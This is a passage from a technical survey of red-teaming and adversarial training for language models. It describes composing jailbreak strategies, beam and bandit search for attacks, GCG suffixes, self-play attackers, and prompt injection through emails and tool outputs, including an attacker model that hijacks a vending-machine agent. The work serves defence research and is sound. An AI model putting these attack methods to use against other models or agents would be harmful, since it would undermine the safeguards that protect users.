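Ten networks are too few to estimate the correlation reliably. A rough 95% confidence interval around 0.36 is −0.4 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be absent or fairly strong. The rankings under random and learned orders agreed even less, with a correlation of 0.16. These two tests differ only in how they choose the order, which suggests that small differences between closely matched networks account for much of the disagreement.

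The ImageNet leaderboard in *CARBEN* (2022), a benchmark from the same group, gives clearer evidence because it compares networks with different training. The pixel-noise network beats the one trained on composed attacks under AutoAttack, 28.9% to 20.9%, but loses under all six changes, 3.1% to 11.7%. A developer who looked only at AutoAttack would choose the network that is weaker against composed attacks.

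### Why robustness to one change can cost another

Composed training reduced robustness to pixel noise. This may be because resisting colour changes and resisting pixel noise place conflicting demands on a network's gradient, as *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) later argued.

A network has to respond to some features of an image to classify it. Let $u$ be the direction of such a feature, and suppose the gradient $g$ must satisfy $g \cdot u \ge C$ for some minimum response $C$. The smallest gradient that does this has length $C/\lVert u \rVert$. A network that ignores colour changes also needs a gradient at right angles to every colour direction. If $u$ makes an angle $\varphi$ with the space of colour directions, the smallest possible length becomes

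$$\frac{C}{\lVert u \rVert \sin\varphi}.$$

At an angle of 30°, the gradient has to be twice as long. Small pixel changes can then raise the loss more, so ignoring colour makes the network more sensitive to noise. The argument applies only to small changes, and only if useful features partly overlap with colour.

Measurements of joint training against several types of attack show a trade-off in robustness between them. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, one earlier method reached 25.5% robust accuracy against pixel noise but 2.9% against a colour attack. Another reached 4.7% against noise and 30.3% against colour. Xie and colleagues got 13.6% against noise and 37.4% against colour with a network that predicts the type of attack and processes the image accordingly. They designed it for images with only one type of attack, and an image with both colour changes and noise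 might not fit either type.

### Choosing attacks during training

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, tested whether an informed choice of attack improves training. They used one of 21 attacks at each training step. Their bandit algorithm favoured attacks whose loss had recently been falling quickly and attacks that seemed to improve robustness to the others, but it still tried rarely used ones. The table shows a weighted average of robust accuracy over the attacks.

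| Choice of attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 33.5% | 16.6% | 40.2% |
| Random | 51.4% | 27.5% | 55.9% |
| Bandit | 51.8% | 28.0% | 57.8% |

Again, random choice provided most of the gain. The bandit's lead on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance, but its 1.9-point lead on SVHN is about four standard errors over five runs. The bandit added less than 1% to the training time, whereas learning orders had added 75%, so even a small gain may be worthwhile. However, these attacks were never combined in one image, so the study is only indirect evidence about composed training.

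Searching has a larger advantage when the goal is to find failures. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) looked for combinations that damage a model's performance while keeping the input close to the original. Their targets were the combinations that no other beat under the two-objective rule also used in Mao and colleagues' genetic search. They knew every target because they had tested all 1,296 settings of four changes beforehand.

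They scored each search by the share of the target set it had found, averaged over the run. On small ImageNet photographs, their genetic algorithm scored 0.70, compared with 0.56 for greedy search and 0.51 for random search. On a text task, greedy search did best under one measure of similarity to the original, scoring 0.78 against 0.51 for random search. But to find every target, the genetic algorithm had to test between 36% and 89% of all the settings, depending on the task. The researchers didn't use the failures for training.

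### Why text may differ

Hsiung and colleagues' experiment made it unusually easy for random combinations to work well, because every attack contained all six changes and only their order was random. Gradients then tuned the strength of each change to suit the current network. With a pool of text strategies, a random draw also determines which strategies to use, and there is usually no gradient to improve a poor choice.

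The image changes can also be set to have no effect, for example by rotating the image by 0° or multiplying its saturation by 1, so an attack with six changes can always reproduce one with five. Some text changes are similarly adjustable, such as typos, which can vary in number. But a role-play frame or a cipher is harder to apply partially, and adding one may spoil an attack that already works. Bugnot and colleagues found this with many pairs of strategies. *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images (2025)*, which tested changes to the structure of prompts for models that read text and images, also found that some composed attacks were less effective than their parts.

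Random text combinations may therefore be weaker training data than random image combinations, so a search could improve on them more. A model learns little about resisting attacks from a garbled prompt it would have refused anyway. But a search that keeps choosing the same few strategies gives the model less variety than random choice does. The image experiments don't test that trade-off, because every attack uses all six changes and the search chooses only their order.

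## Training language models on attacks found by search

As of December 2026, no published study has trained a language model on attacks found by beam search over combinations of strategies. Liu and Xiao present their beam search as a method of attack, not of training. Other researchers have trained models on random combinations of strategies, attacks found by other kinds of search, and attacks generated by models that learn to attack. Their experiments test most of the steps that training with beam search would need.

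### The training loop

One round of training on searched attacks has six steps:

1. Search for attacks that work on the current version of the model.
2. Confirm the successes by running the attacks on new requests and checking the verdicts with a second judge or a person.
3. Pair each attack with the response that the model should have given.
4. Add harmless prompts that look like attacks, each with a helpful answer, and ordinary training examples to preserve the model's other abilities.
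5. Train the model on the mixture.
6. Search again, because the old attacks may have stopped working while others still succeed.

Errors in the second step carry over into training. If a combination garbles a request so badly that it no longer asks for anything harmful, but the judge still flags the answer, the model learns to refuse harmless text. The risk grows as the model improves and real successes become rare.

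The right response to a jailbreak is usually a refusal. For a prompt injection, the model should ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task.

A trainer can simply show the model good responses to copy, or can show it a good and a bad response to the same attack and train it to prefer the good one. Diao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SEAS*, used the second method, called direct preference optimisation. For an attack $p$, a safe response $r_0$ and a harmful response $r_1$, the loss is

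$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(r_0\mid p)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r_0\mid p)} - \log\frac{\pi(r_1\mid p)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r_1\mid p)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model now gives a response, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability it gave before the round, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the safe response becomes more likely and the harmful one less likely.

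The training method made a large difference. Before safety training, attacks on a model based on Llama 3 8B succeeded on 62.2% of the researchers' test prompts. The rate was 67.9% after one pass of training the model to copy good responses, and 21.4% after one pass of preference training on the same data.

The target model answered each attack five times, and both responses in each pair came from those answers. An attack that succeeded all five times would therefore yield no pair, so the model would never train on the attacks it most needed to resist. A trainer can avoid this by writing the missing safe response or having another model write it.

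The harmless look-alikes in the fourth step should use the same strategies as the attacks. If an attack hides a harmful request in a letter and puts the letter in cipher, its look-alike could hide a request for a bread recipe in the same way. Without such look-alikes, the model can learn to refuse every letter in cipher.

### The cost of a beam search in each round

The beam search would carry out the first step. The width-8 search over 50 strategies described earlier takes 58,000 responses from the target when it tests each candidate on 50 requests. That is practical, since Diao and colleagues collected 125,000 responses per round. Running a separate search for each request, as Liu and Xiao do, would take many more responses. At 1,160 attempts per turn, one turn for each of 5,000 requests would take 5.8 million responses.

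The final beam holds only eight combinations, which may share most of their strategies, so training a model on those alone would provide little variety. But the search has also tested more than a thousand others. If 10% of the 58,000 responses are real successes, the developer already has 5,800 successful attacks. These all use the same 50 requests, so it would make sense to also apply the best 100 combinations to 100 new requests each, which raises the total from 58,000 to 68,000 responses per round.

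*WildTeaming at Scale* measures how varied each method's successful attacks are. The researchers gave each method 30 attempts per request, recorded how often it found at least one successful attack, at least two clearly different ones, and so on up to five, and averaged the five rates. Against the open model Vicuna 7B, combining random strategies scored 88.1%. PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps revising its prompt, scored 59.5%. AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that predates AutoDAN-Turbo, scored 19.4%, close to the 20% a method would score if it always found one attack but never a second. All three found at least one attack for about nine requests in ten, so their usual success rates were similar despite the difference in variety.

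### A fixed dataset of composed attacks

The same project produced WildJailbreak, a public dataset of about 262,000 prompts with responses. The researchers identified 35 attack strategies by hand in about 200 prompts from real conversations, then had GPT-4 look for these and new ones in the full set of almost 17,000 prompts. Each attack in the dataset combines two to seven strategies drawn at random from the resulting pool.

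| Type of prompt | Number | Response in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 50,050 | Refusal |
| Plain harmless request that resembles a harmful one | 50,050 | Helpful answer |
| Harmful request with composed strategies | 82,728 | Refusal |
| Harmless request with composed strategies | 78,706 | Helpful answer |

Filters removed attacks that had drifted off topic or become harmless, but nobody checked whether the rest succeeded against the model being trained. Training with this dataset therefore skips the first two steps of the loop, and any developer can use it to train any model.

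The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples, with refusals removed, and 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak. They also trained versions on parts of the dataset. The first three columns of the table show attack success rates. DAN is a separate collection of jailbreak templates that people wrote and shared.

| Safety data | Plain harmful requests | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless look-alikes refused |
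|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Attacks only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| Attacks and look-alikes | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Plain harmful requests and attacks | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Developers need to train models on both plain requests and attacks. A model trained only on plain requests still complied with most composed attacks, and a model trained on attacks and look-alikes complied with a fifth of the plain harmful requests.

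When trained without harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless look-alikes. Adding the harmless half of the dataset reduced this to 1.6% (four of 250 prompts) and raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks by only 1.5 points. The model refused about 9% of the plain harmless requests in XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, with or without the dataset. General ability also changed little, with the score rising on one conversation benchmark and falling slightly on another.

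Adding the harmless look-alikes to the training attacks also made the model more resistant to outside attacks, reducing DAN's success rate from 44.3% to 16.0%. One explanation is that a model trained only on attacks can learn to refuse prompts written in a familiar style, which doesn't help against attacks in an unfamiliar one. When harmless prompts share that style, the model has to base its refusals on the content of the request. The training set with look-alikes probably also contained more safety data, which could account for some of the improvement.

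In a separate experiment, adding just 2,000 safety examples to 150,000 general ones helped considerably, but the model needed up to 60,000 safety examples to behave well on more than 95% of harmful and harmless prompts.

### Refreshing the attacks during training

A fixed dataset doesn't change as the model learns. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2, a training method that keeps updating its attacks using GCG, the gradient method for tuning a suffix. At the time, GCG took about 20 minutes on one A100 (a data-centre GPU) to make one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. Making eight new attacks for each of 500 training steps would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

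R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves them a little at a time. At each training step it draws eight, runs five steps of GCG on each against the current model, and updates the model. Every 50 training steps it restarts a fifth of the pool so that the attacks don't become too similar. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

The model trains on two losses for each attack $x$. If $t$ is the harmful opening that the attacker wants and $t_{\text{refusal}}$ is a fixed refusal,

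$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - \Pr(t \mid x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log \Pr(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x).$$

The first loss falls from 2.3 to 0.01 as the probability of the harmful opening falls from 0.9 to 0.01. A third loss, computed on ordinary conversations, preserves the model's general ability.

GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B, which had been the most resistant models. The R2D2 model also resisted every attack in the comparison better than a similar model trained without R2D2, though the gains were smaller against PAIR, TAP and other methods that work very differently from GCG.

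GCG could no longer reach a low loss on the trained model, even with many steps. Few successful suffixes may have remained, or the gradients may have become less useful for finding them, as happened with the image classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested. Training helped less against attacks that don't use gradients, which suggests that less useful gradients were at least part of the reason.

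The trained model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for a related model. MT-Bench doesn't measure over-refusal.

### Retraining the attacker between rounds

Diao and colleagues trained both the attacker model and the target model. In each round, the attacker wrote prompts and the target answered them. The researchers then trained the attacker to prefer prompts that had worked and the target to prefer its safe responses. They saved every version of both models and tested each attacker against each target. The table shows the attack success rates for the models based on Llama 3 8B.

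| | Original target | Target after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Attacker after round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| Attacker after round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| Attacker after round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

After three rounds of training, the newest attacker still succeeded against the newest target 74% of the time. Testing with only the original attacker would have made the problem look nearly solved, as would the fixed test prompts, whose success rate fell from 62.2% to 7.0%. In the third round, both models trained on the same set of attacks. The target learned to resist many of them, while the attacker learned to write different ones that worked better.

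When the researchers repeated the experiment with the smaller Qwen 2.5 3B, the attacker did not stay ahead, and the newest attacker succeeded only 1.1% of the time against the newest target. This attacker was weaker from the start, succeeding only 57% of the time even against the original target, which probably explains most of the difference. A low success rate after training can therefore mean that the attacker is weak.

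Training in rounds also worked better than training once on the same data. When the researchers pooled the examples from all three rounds and trained the original Llama target on them in one go, attacks succeeded on 26.8% of the test prompts, compared with 7.0% after training in rounds. The pooled examples already included attacks found against the successively stronger targets, so the difference shows the benefit of training in stages, separately from the benefit of fresh attacks.

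Over-refusal on XSTest stayed roughly stable over the three rounds. The target came to refuse fewer of the 300 harmless prompts that experts had written in the style of attacks.

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, found a similar pattern with a different attacker. Their attacker model receives only a written safety policy, such as a description of what counts as violent crime, and generates thousands of prompts at once. The attacker is not trained in the basic version, but in the stronger version it learns from prompts that worked on the current target. An attack counts as successful only if a judge labels all five of the target's responses unsafe.

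The researchers trained the target to refuse the successful attacks, attacked it again, and repeated the process. They also retrained the stronger attacker against the updated target each time.

| Safety training so far | Fixed attacker | Retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No extra rounds | 21.1% | 48.4% |
| One round | 17.5% | 42.1% |
| Two rounds | 13.7% | 39.4% |

Two rounds of training cut the fixed attacker's success by about a third and the retrained attacker's by about a fifth. The retrained attacker's prompts remained varied, so it wasn't relying on a single remaining weakness. The two columns come from separate targets, each trained against its own attacker, so they don't show how well a target trained against the fixed attacker would resist the retrained one.

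These evaluations need many more responses than a beam search. With 14 policies, 20,000 prompts per policy and five responses to each prompt, one full evaluation takes 1.4 million responses.

### Self-play

In self-play, the attacker and the defender learn at the same time. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles. The attacker receives a plain request, either harmful or harmless, and rewrites it to look like something else while keeping its intent. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and responds to it. Both can reason privately before they write. A judge model then decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the defender refused.

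The defender gains points for a harmless response and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and loses them for doing the opposite. If each part is worth one point, the main outcomes are:

| Prompt | Defender's response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
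| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Gives a harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

The attacker gets a separate reward for keeping the original intent, which stops it from winning by turning harmless requests into harmful ones. The reward for answering harmless prompts discourages over-refusal.

The researchers also prove a safety guarantee for a simpler version of the game. Suppose refusing always scores 0 for the defender and harmful responses score below 0. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The defender could always refuse, so its score at equilibrium must be at least 0. The attacker can't lower that score by switching to another prompt, so the defender's average score on each prompt must also be at least 0.

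The guarantee depends on the judge being right and on training reaching an equilibrium, which nobody can confirm for a large model. It also doesn't rule out over-refusal, since a model that refuses everything meets the condition.

The experiments started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. The table compares self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. Some versions also included training on ordinary chat. The last column is the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

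| Training | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless look-alikes answered | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 93.7% | 99.2% | 73.8% |
| Fixed attacks | 69.5% | 54.2% | 94.4% | 44.3% |
| Self-play | 53.6% | 53.7% | 91.8% | 40.9% |
| Fixed attacks and chat | 43.2% | 45.2% | 89.4% | 58.4% |
| Self-play and chat | 24.0% | 39.6% | 80.6% | 59.2% |

The paper's abstract attributes a 65.5% improvement on WildJailbreak attacks to self-play. That figure compares a model trained with self-play and chat data to one trained on fixed attacks without chat data, so part of the improvement comes from the chat data. Compared with training on fixed attacks, self-play reduced the attack success rate by 44% when both models were trained with chat data and by 23% when neither was.

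Self-play also led to more over-refusal. With chat data, the self-play model failed to answer 19.4% of the harmless look-alikes, compared with 10.6% for the model trained on fixed attacks. Self-play still had the higher average of attacks resisted and look-alikes answered, at 78.3% compared with 73.1% for fixed attacks. Instruction following fell by about 15 points for both models, while knowledge and reasoning scores barely changed.

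An attacker trained against a fixed defender settled on a few kinds of attack and kept returning to disinformation campaigns, even when the original request was about something else. In self-play, the defender learned to resist these attacks, and the attacks became more varied as training went on.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes self-play on a much larger scale. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it used for some of its largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial training on text. The company had already found and patched weaknesses in its browser agent using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

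GPT-Red trains against a varied group of defender models in simulated settings. Each setting specifies what the attacker controls, such as an email, a web banner or the output of a tool, and what counts as a success. GPT-Red earns reward for causing a valid failure. The defenders earn reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so a defender that stops working altogether gains little.

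OpenAI tested GPT-Red in recreated settings from an earlier prompt injection contest, which had not been part of its training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts each side had. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also took over an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It made the agent lower the price of an expensive item, order a costly one to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

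OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest model in July 2026, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, it failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a new class of direct injection that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but it succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

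The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red eventually found an indirect injection that worked, while the 0.05% is the average success rate of single attempts at direct injection, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If attempts were independent, 1,000 attempts, each with a 0.05% success rate, would have a 39% chance of producing at least one success.

GPT-Red had finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, so the test used new settings but an attacker that GPT-5.6 had already trained against. The equivalent success rate against Diao and colleagues' final Llama target was 24.9% for the attacker whose prompts it had just trained on, and 74% for the next attacker. A version of GPT-Red retrained against GPT-5.6 might also do much better than 0.05%, and OpenAI reports that further self-play has continued to find new threats to existing models.

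OpenAI states that the training did not affect normal capabilities and that the model did not become robust by refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI tested for both but does not report the scores.

### How far this evidence applies to beam search

WildJailbreak is the closest substitute for the training data that a beam search would produce, because its attacks are explicit combinations of strategies. A model trained on it can learn to resist such combinations without refusing harmless prompts that look similar. All of its combinations are random, so it can't be used to test whether combinations found by search would be better.

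The experiments with attackers that adapt show that the search should be rerun after each round of training, and that a fixed test can make a model look much safer than it is. However, these attackers learn whatever wording works rather than testing combinations of strategies from a list. Most of the experiments also change the attacker, the amount of data and the training method at the same time, so they can't isolate the value of a better search.

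*AdvPrompter* (2024) uses beam search to produce training data, but the search builds a suffix token by token instead of combining strategies. An attacker model proposes 48 possible next tokens for each of the four suffixes in the beam. The search then draws the next four suffixes at random, favouring those that make a harmful answer more likely. The attacker trains on the finished suffixes, so it proposes better tokens in the next search. Keeping four suffixes gave clearly better results than greedy search.

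Training took about 16 hours on two A100s for targets with 7 billion parameters, and afterwards the attacker could write new suffixes without search. With ten tries per request, it succeeded on 87.5% of unseen requests against Vicuna 7B but only 7.7% against Llama 2 7B. Training it first on attacks that had worked against another model raised its success rate against Llama 2 to 46.1%. A developer could use beam search over strategies in the same way, running the search occasionally and training an attacker on the results. The attacker could then write training prompts with much less compute than the search needs.

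Searched combinations could make better or worse training data than random ones. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, an article about Zymet and colleagues' bandit, points out that a random sampler can't favour combinations similar to those that have just worked. This wastes many trials for a team building training data for one model. But the bandit chose increasingly similar requests when it concentrated on what worked, so its successes might cover fewer of the model's weaknesses.

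To test this directly, researchers would give a beam search and a random sampler the same pool of strategies and the same 58,000 responses. They would confirm which attacks succeeded, then train two copies of a model, one on each method's successes, with equal numbers of attacks and the same harmless data. They would then attack both copies with a new search. Training a third copy on unfiltered random combinations would show whether selecting only successful attacks helps.

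### Learning the attacker's habits

Results on attacks from other sources suggest that a model trained on one source learns partly to recognise that source and partly to refuse harmful requests in general. In the WildJailbreak experiment, the success rate of the dataset's own kind of attack fell from 71.0% to 1.7%, while that of DAN attacks fell from 66.0% to 14.0%. Some of what the model learned carried over to DAN attacks, but they still succeeded about eight times as often as the familiar kind. This may be a lenient test, because people wrote both the DAN templates and the prompts from which the researchers mined their strategies.

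Some of the learning doesn't depend on attacks. Safety training on plain requests alone, without any jailbreaks, reduced DAN's success rate from 66.0% to 43.7%.

Training on fixed attacks seems to encourage habits that don't carry over to other attacks the most. In Liu and colleagues' study, the defender trained on fixed attacks soon produced almost no harmful responses to them, yet 69.5% of WildJailbreak attacks still worked on it. Self-play did better on WildJailbreak, but against DAN, self-play without chat data did no better than training on fixed attacks.

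Training on more varied attacks seems to help. *MixAT* (2025) combines rewritten prompts with small changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which gradients can tune quickly. The researchers tested a range of attacks, including some not used in training. At least one attack succeeded on fewer than 20% of requests, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) also reports better resistance to unseen attacks after training on varied combinations of strategies.

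If a beam search kept choosing the same few strategies, the model might learn to resist only those strategies. Testing it on new requests, or on new combinations of the same strategies, wouldn't reveal this. A developer with a pool of 50 strategies could set ten aside and search only the other 40, which would take 920 attempts per request instead of 1,160. After training, the developer would attack the model with combinations that include the ten set aside. If the model resisted new combinations of the 40 but failed on these, it would have learned to recognise the strategies in its training data but little about the requests behind them.

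## How much of the attack space the search covers

When a beam search finds a working combination, it shows that the model has a weakness. A search that finds none is harder to interpret, because it skips many combinations of the base strategies, and some attacks cannot be produced by any combination of them.

### What a failed search shows

The search considered earlier has 50 strategies, combines up to four of them and uses a beam width of 8. It tests only the first eight strategies on their own and makes 8 + 8 × (49 + 48 + 47) = 1,160 attempts. There are 251,175 possible sets of one to four strategies.

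When the search tries a combination and it fails, that is direct but limited evidence that the combination doesn't work. If a combination fails on all 50 test requests, its true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%, because a combination with that rate has a 5% chance of failing 50 times in a row. A search against a single request usually tries each combination only once, and a combination that works 60% of the time has a 40% chance of failing that attempt. The attacker model might also have written a better prompt for the same combination on a second try.

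The search skipped at least 251,175 − 1,160 = 250,015 sets, and its failure is only indirect evidence about them. If the scores of partial combinations help predict how well larger ones work, the skipped sets are probably weaker than the ones it tried. But if nearly every score was zero, the search had no basis for choosing which combinations to extend and might easily have missed a good one.

A failed search provides no evidence about attacks that can't be built from the strategies in its pool. For example, no combination of role-play frames and rewordings will produce one of GCG's gradient-tuned suffixes. The pool also leaves out any strategy that nobody has thought of yet.

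A beam search that finds no successful attack is weak evidence about attackers who have a longer list of strategies or a better way of searching it. A similar limit applies to fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find bugs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to estimate the risk that an attacker will find a vulnerability the tester missed, but the estimate applies only to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient tool.

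### Many successes from one weakness

A successful search can also give a misleading picture, because the combinations that survive in a beam often share the same parents.

Suppose after two steps the pair ab succeeds on 40% of requests and the other seven pairs in the beam succeed on 30%. If adding a third strategy usually changes the rate by only a few points, the best eight of ab's 48 extensions will probably fill the next beam. All 376 combinations tested in the last step then contain both a and b. If these combinations also succeed on 40% of requests on average, testing each on 50 requests produces 7,520 successful attacks, but training the model to resist ab might stop nearly all of those attacks.

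The number of successes is therefore a poor measure of how many weaknesses a search has found. A better one is the effective number of combinations, which depends on how evenly the successes are spread. If combination $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the successes, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

and the effective number is $e^H$. If 100 successes come from two combinations, 50 each, the effective number is 2. If forty combinations have equal shares, it is 40. If one combination produces 90 of the 100 successes and ten others produce one each, the effective number is only 1.7, although eleven combinations worked.

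This formula treats abc and abd as completely different. Timm and colleagues use a measure that also discounts overlap. They compare two combinations by dividing the number of strategies they share by the number that appear in either one. If $\mathbf{R}$ is the table of these similarities and $\mathbf{w}$ lists the weight of each combination, the effective number is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_v w_v\right)^2}{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{R}\,\mathbf{w}}.$$

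Suppose a final beam has eight combinations that share three strategies and differ only in the fourth. Any two combinations contain five distinct strategies between them and share three, so their similarity is 0.6. With equal weights, the effective number is 64/(8 + 56 × 0.6), or about 1.5. Timm and colleagues ignore strategies that every tested candidate contains. Their method would therefore ignore the three shared strategies and count eight distinct attacks if applied to the final beam alone, so a red-teamer should apply it to all the candidates in the search.

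Even combinations with no strategies in common may exploit the same weakness inside the model. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, extracted a pattern of internal activity from one class of jailbreaks and found they could use it to weaken other, quite different classes. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* argues that attacks generally work by suppressing a single internal feature linked to refusal. If so, forty different combinations could all exploit one weakness, and training against a few of them might help against the rest. But the protection is incomplete in practice, since training on WildJailbreak's attacks helped much less against DAN's.

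A red-teamer can keep the beam more varied by limiting how many extensions of each parent survive. They can also remove strategies a and b from the pool after the first search and search again. If the second search also succeeds, the model has at least one weakness that doesn't depend on either strategy.

### Estimating what remains undiscovered

The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next success will come from a combination not yet seen. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime work on the Enigma cipher. If $f_1$ combinations have appeared exactly once among $n$ successes, the estimate is

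$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If 12 combinations have each appeared exactly once in 100 successes, there is about a 12% chance that the next success will use a new combination. This estimate comes from removing one of the 100 successes at random and treating it as the next to arrive. Its combination would be new only if none of the other 99 successes used it, which is true for 12 of the 100.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this estimate to fuzzing by treating each path through a program as a species and each test input as an animal caught in a survey. In a test of an image-processing program, 447 paths had each appeared only once after 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day and 125 million inputs, it was less than 1 in a million.

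Ecologists also estimate how many species exist in total. If a survey has found $S$ species, with $f_1$ seen once and $f_2$ seen twice, the Chao1 estimate is

$$\hat S = S + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

Suppose the 100 successes came from 30 different combinations, of which 12 were seen once and eight were seen twice. Chao's estimate of the total is then about 39, so roughly nine working combinations remain undiscovered. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies such methods to machine learning, describes Chao's estimate as a lower bound.

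These estimates assume random sampling, with a fixed chance of drawing each combination. A beam search violates this assumption in two ways. First, the researcher decides how often to test each combination, and the estimate depends mostly on that choice. If the search tries every combination once, every successful combination succeeds exactly once, and the Good-Turing estimate is 100%. If it tries each one on 50 requests, few combinations will succeed exactly once, and the estimate may be close to zero.

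The second problem is that the search changes what it samples as it learns. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that the chance of finding a particular error rises during a search guided by feedback. In Böhme's earlier fuzzing test, the statistical forecast after ten minutes was that the inputs would cover 71.7% of the program's statements by minute 15. They actually covered 83.3%, because the fuzzer had found a productive kind of input and started building on it. Böhme found that this bias fades over long runs, as discoveries slow down. A beam search over combinations of four strategies has only four steps, so the bias has little time to fade.

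A red-teamer can estimate the share of all combinations that work by setting aside part of the budget to test random ones. If none of $n$ random combinations works, that share is probably below $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). The estimate covers only attacks that can be built from the strategies in the pool. Böhme compares this limit to that of a light trap, which can't catch insects that aren't attracted to light.

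### Searches that reward variety

A search can also aim for variety directly. Rainbow Teaming, by Samvelyan and colleagues, uses a grid that pairs ten kinds of risk with ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that pair.

In each step, the system picks a stored prompt at random and a different cell to attack from, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the stored prompt for that cell's risk and then for its style. If the target model's response to the new prompt is more unsafe than its response to the cell's current prompt, the new prompt replaces the current one. Prompts compete only within a cell, so one strong style can't push out all the others as it could in a beam. The search did worse when it couldn't reuse prompts from one cell as starting points for attacks in another.

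After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the stored prompts succeeded against two Llama chat models, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. But filling every cell of the grid doesn't guarantee variety. The system labels each prompt with its target risk and style without checking that the prompt matches them, and nearly identical prompts can fill several cells. To prevent such duplicates, Samvelyan and colleagues discarded any rewrite too similar to the prompt it came from, which removed about 24% of all rewrites. Removing this filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised a measure of overlap between the prompts from 0.42 to 0.79.

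*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) used a larger grid of 154 cells, which combines 14 kinds of risk with 11 attack styles. Judge models assign each prompt to a cell. The method trains four attacker models, each responsible for some of the styles, and rewards an attacker only when a prompt is harmful and has the requested risk and style.

The researchers report coverage, which is the share of cells that contain a prompt, and the QD-Score (for "quality-diversity"), which is the sum of the best harm score in every cell. A harm score is the judge's probability that the response is unsafe, so the maximum QD-Score is 154. The table shows coverage followed by the QD-Score.

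| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark prompts | 11%, 6.6 | 12%, 2.2 | 13%, 3.1 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%, 32.1 | 66%, 53.2 | 46%, 60.0 |
| GFlowNets, the best earlier trained attacker | 74%, 80.2 | 75%, 77.0 | 80%, 101.3 |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96%, 102.2 | 98%, 93.9 | 98%, 130.2 |

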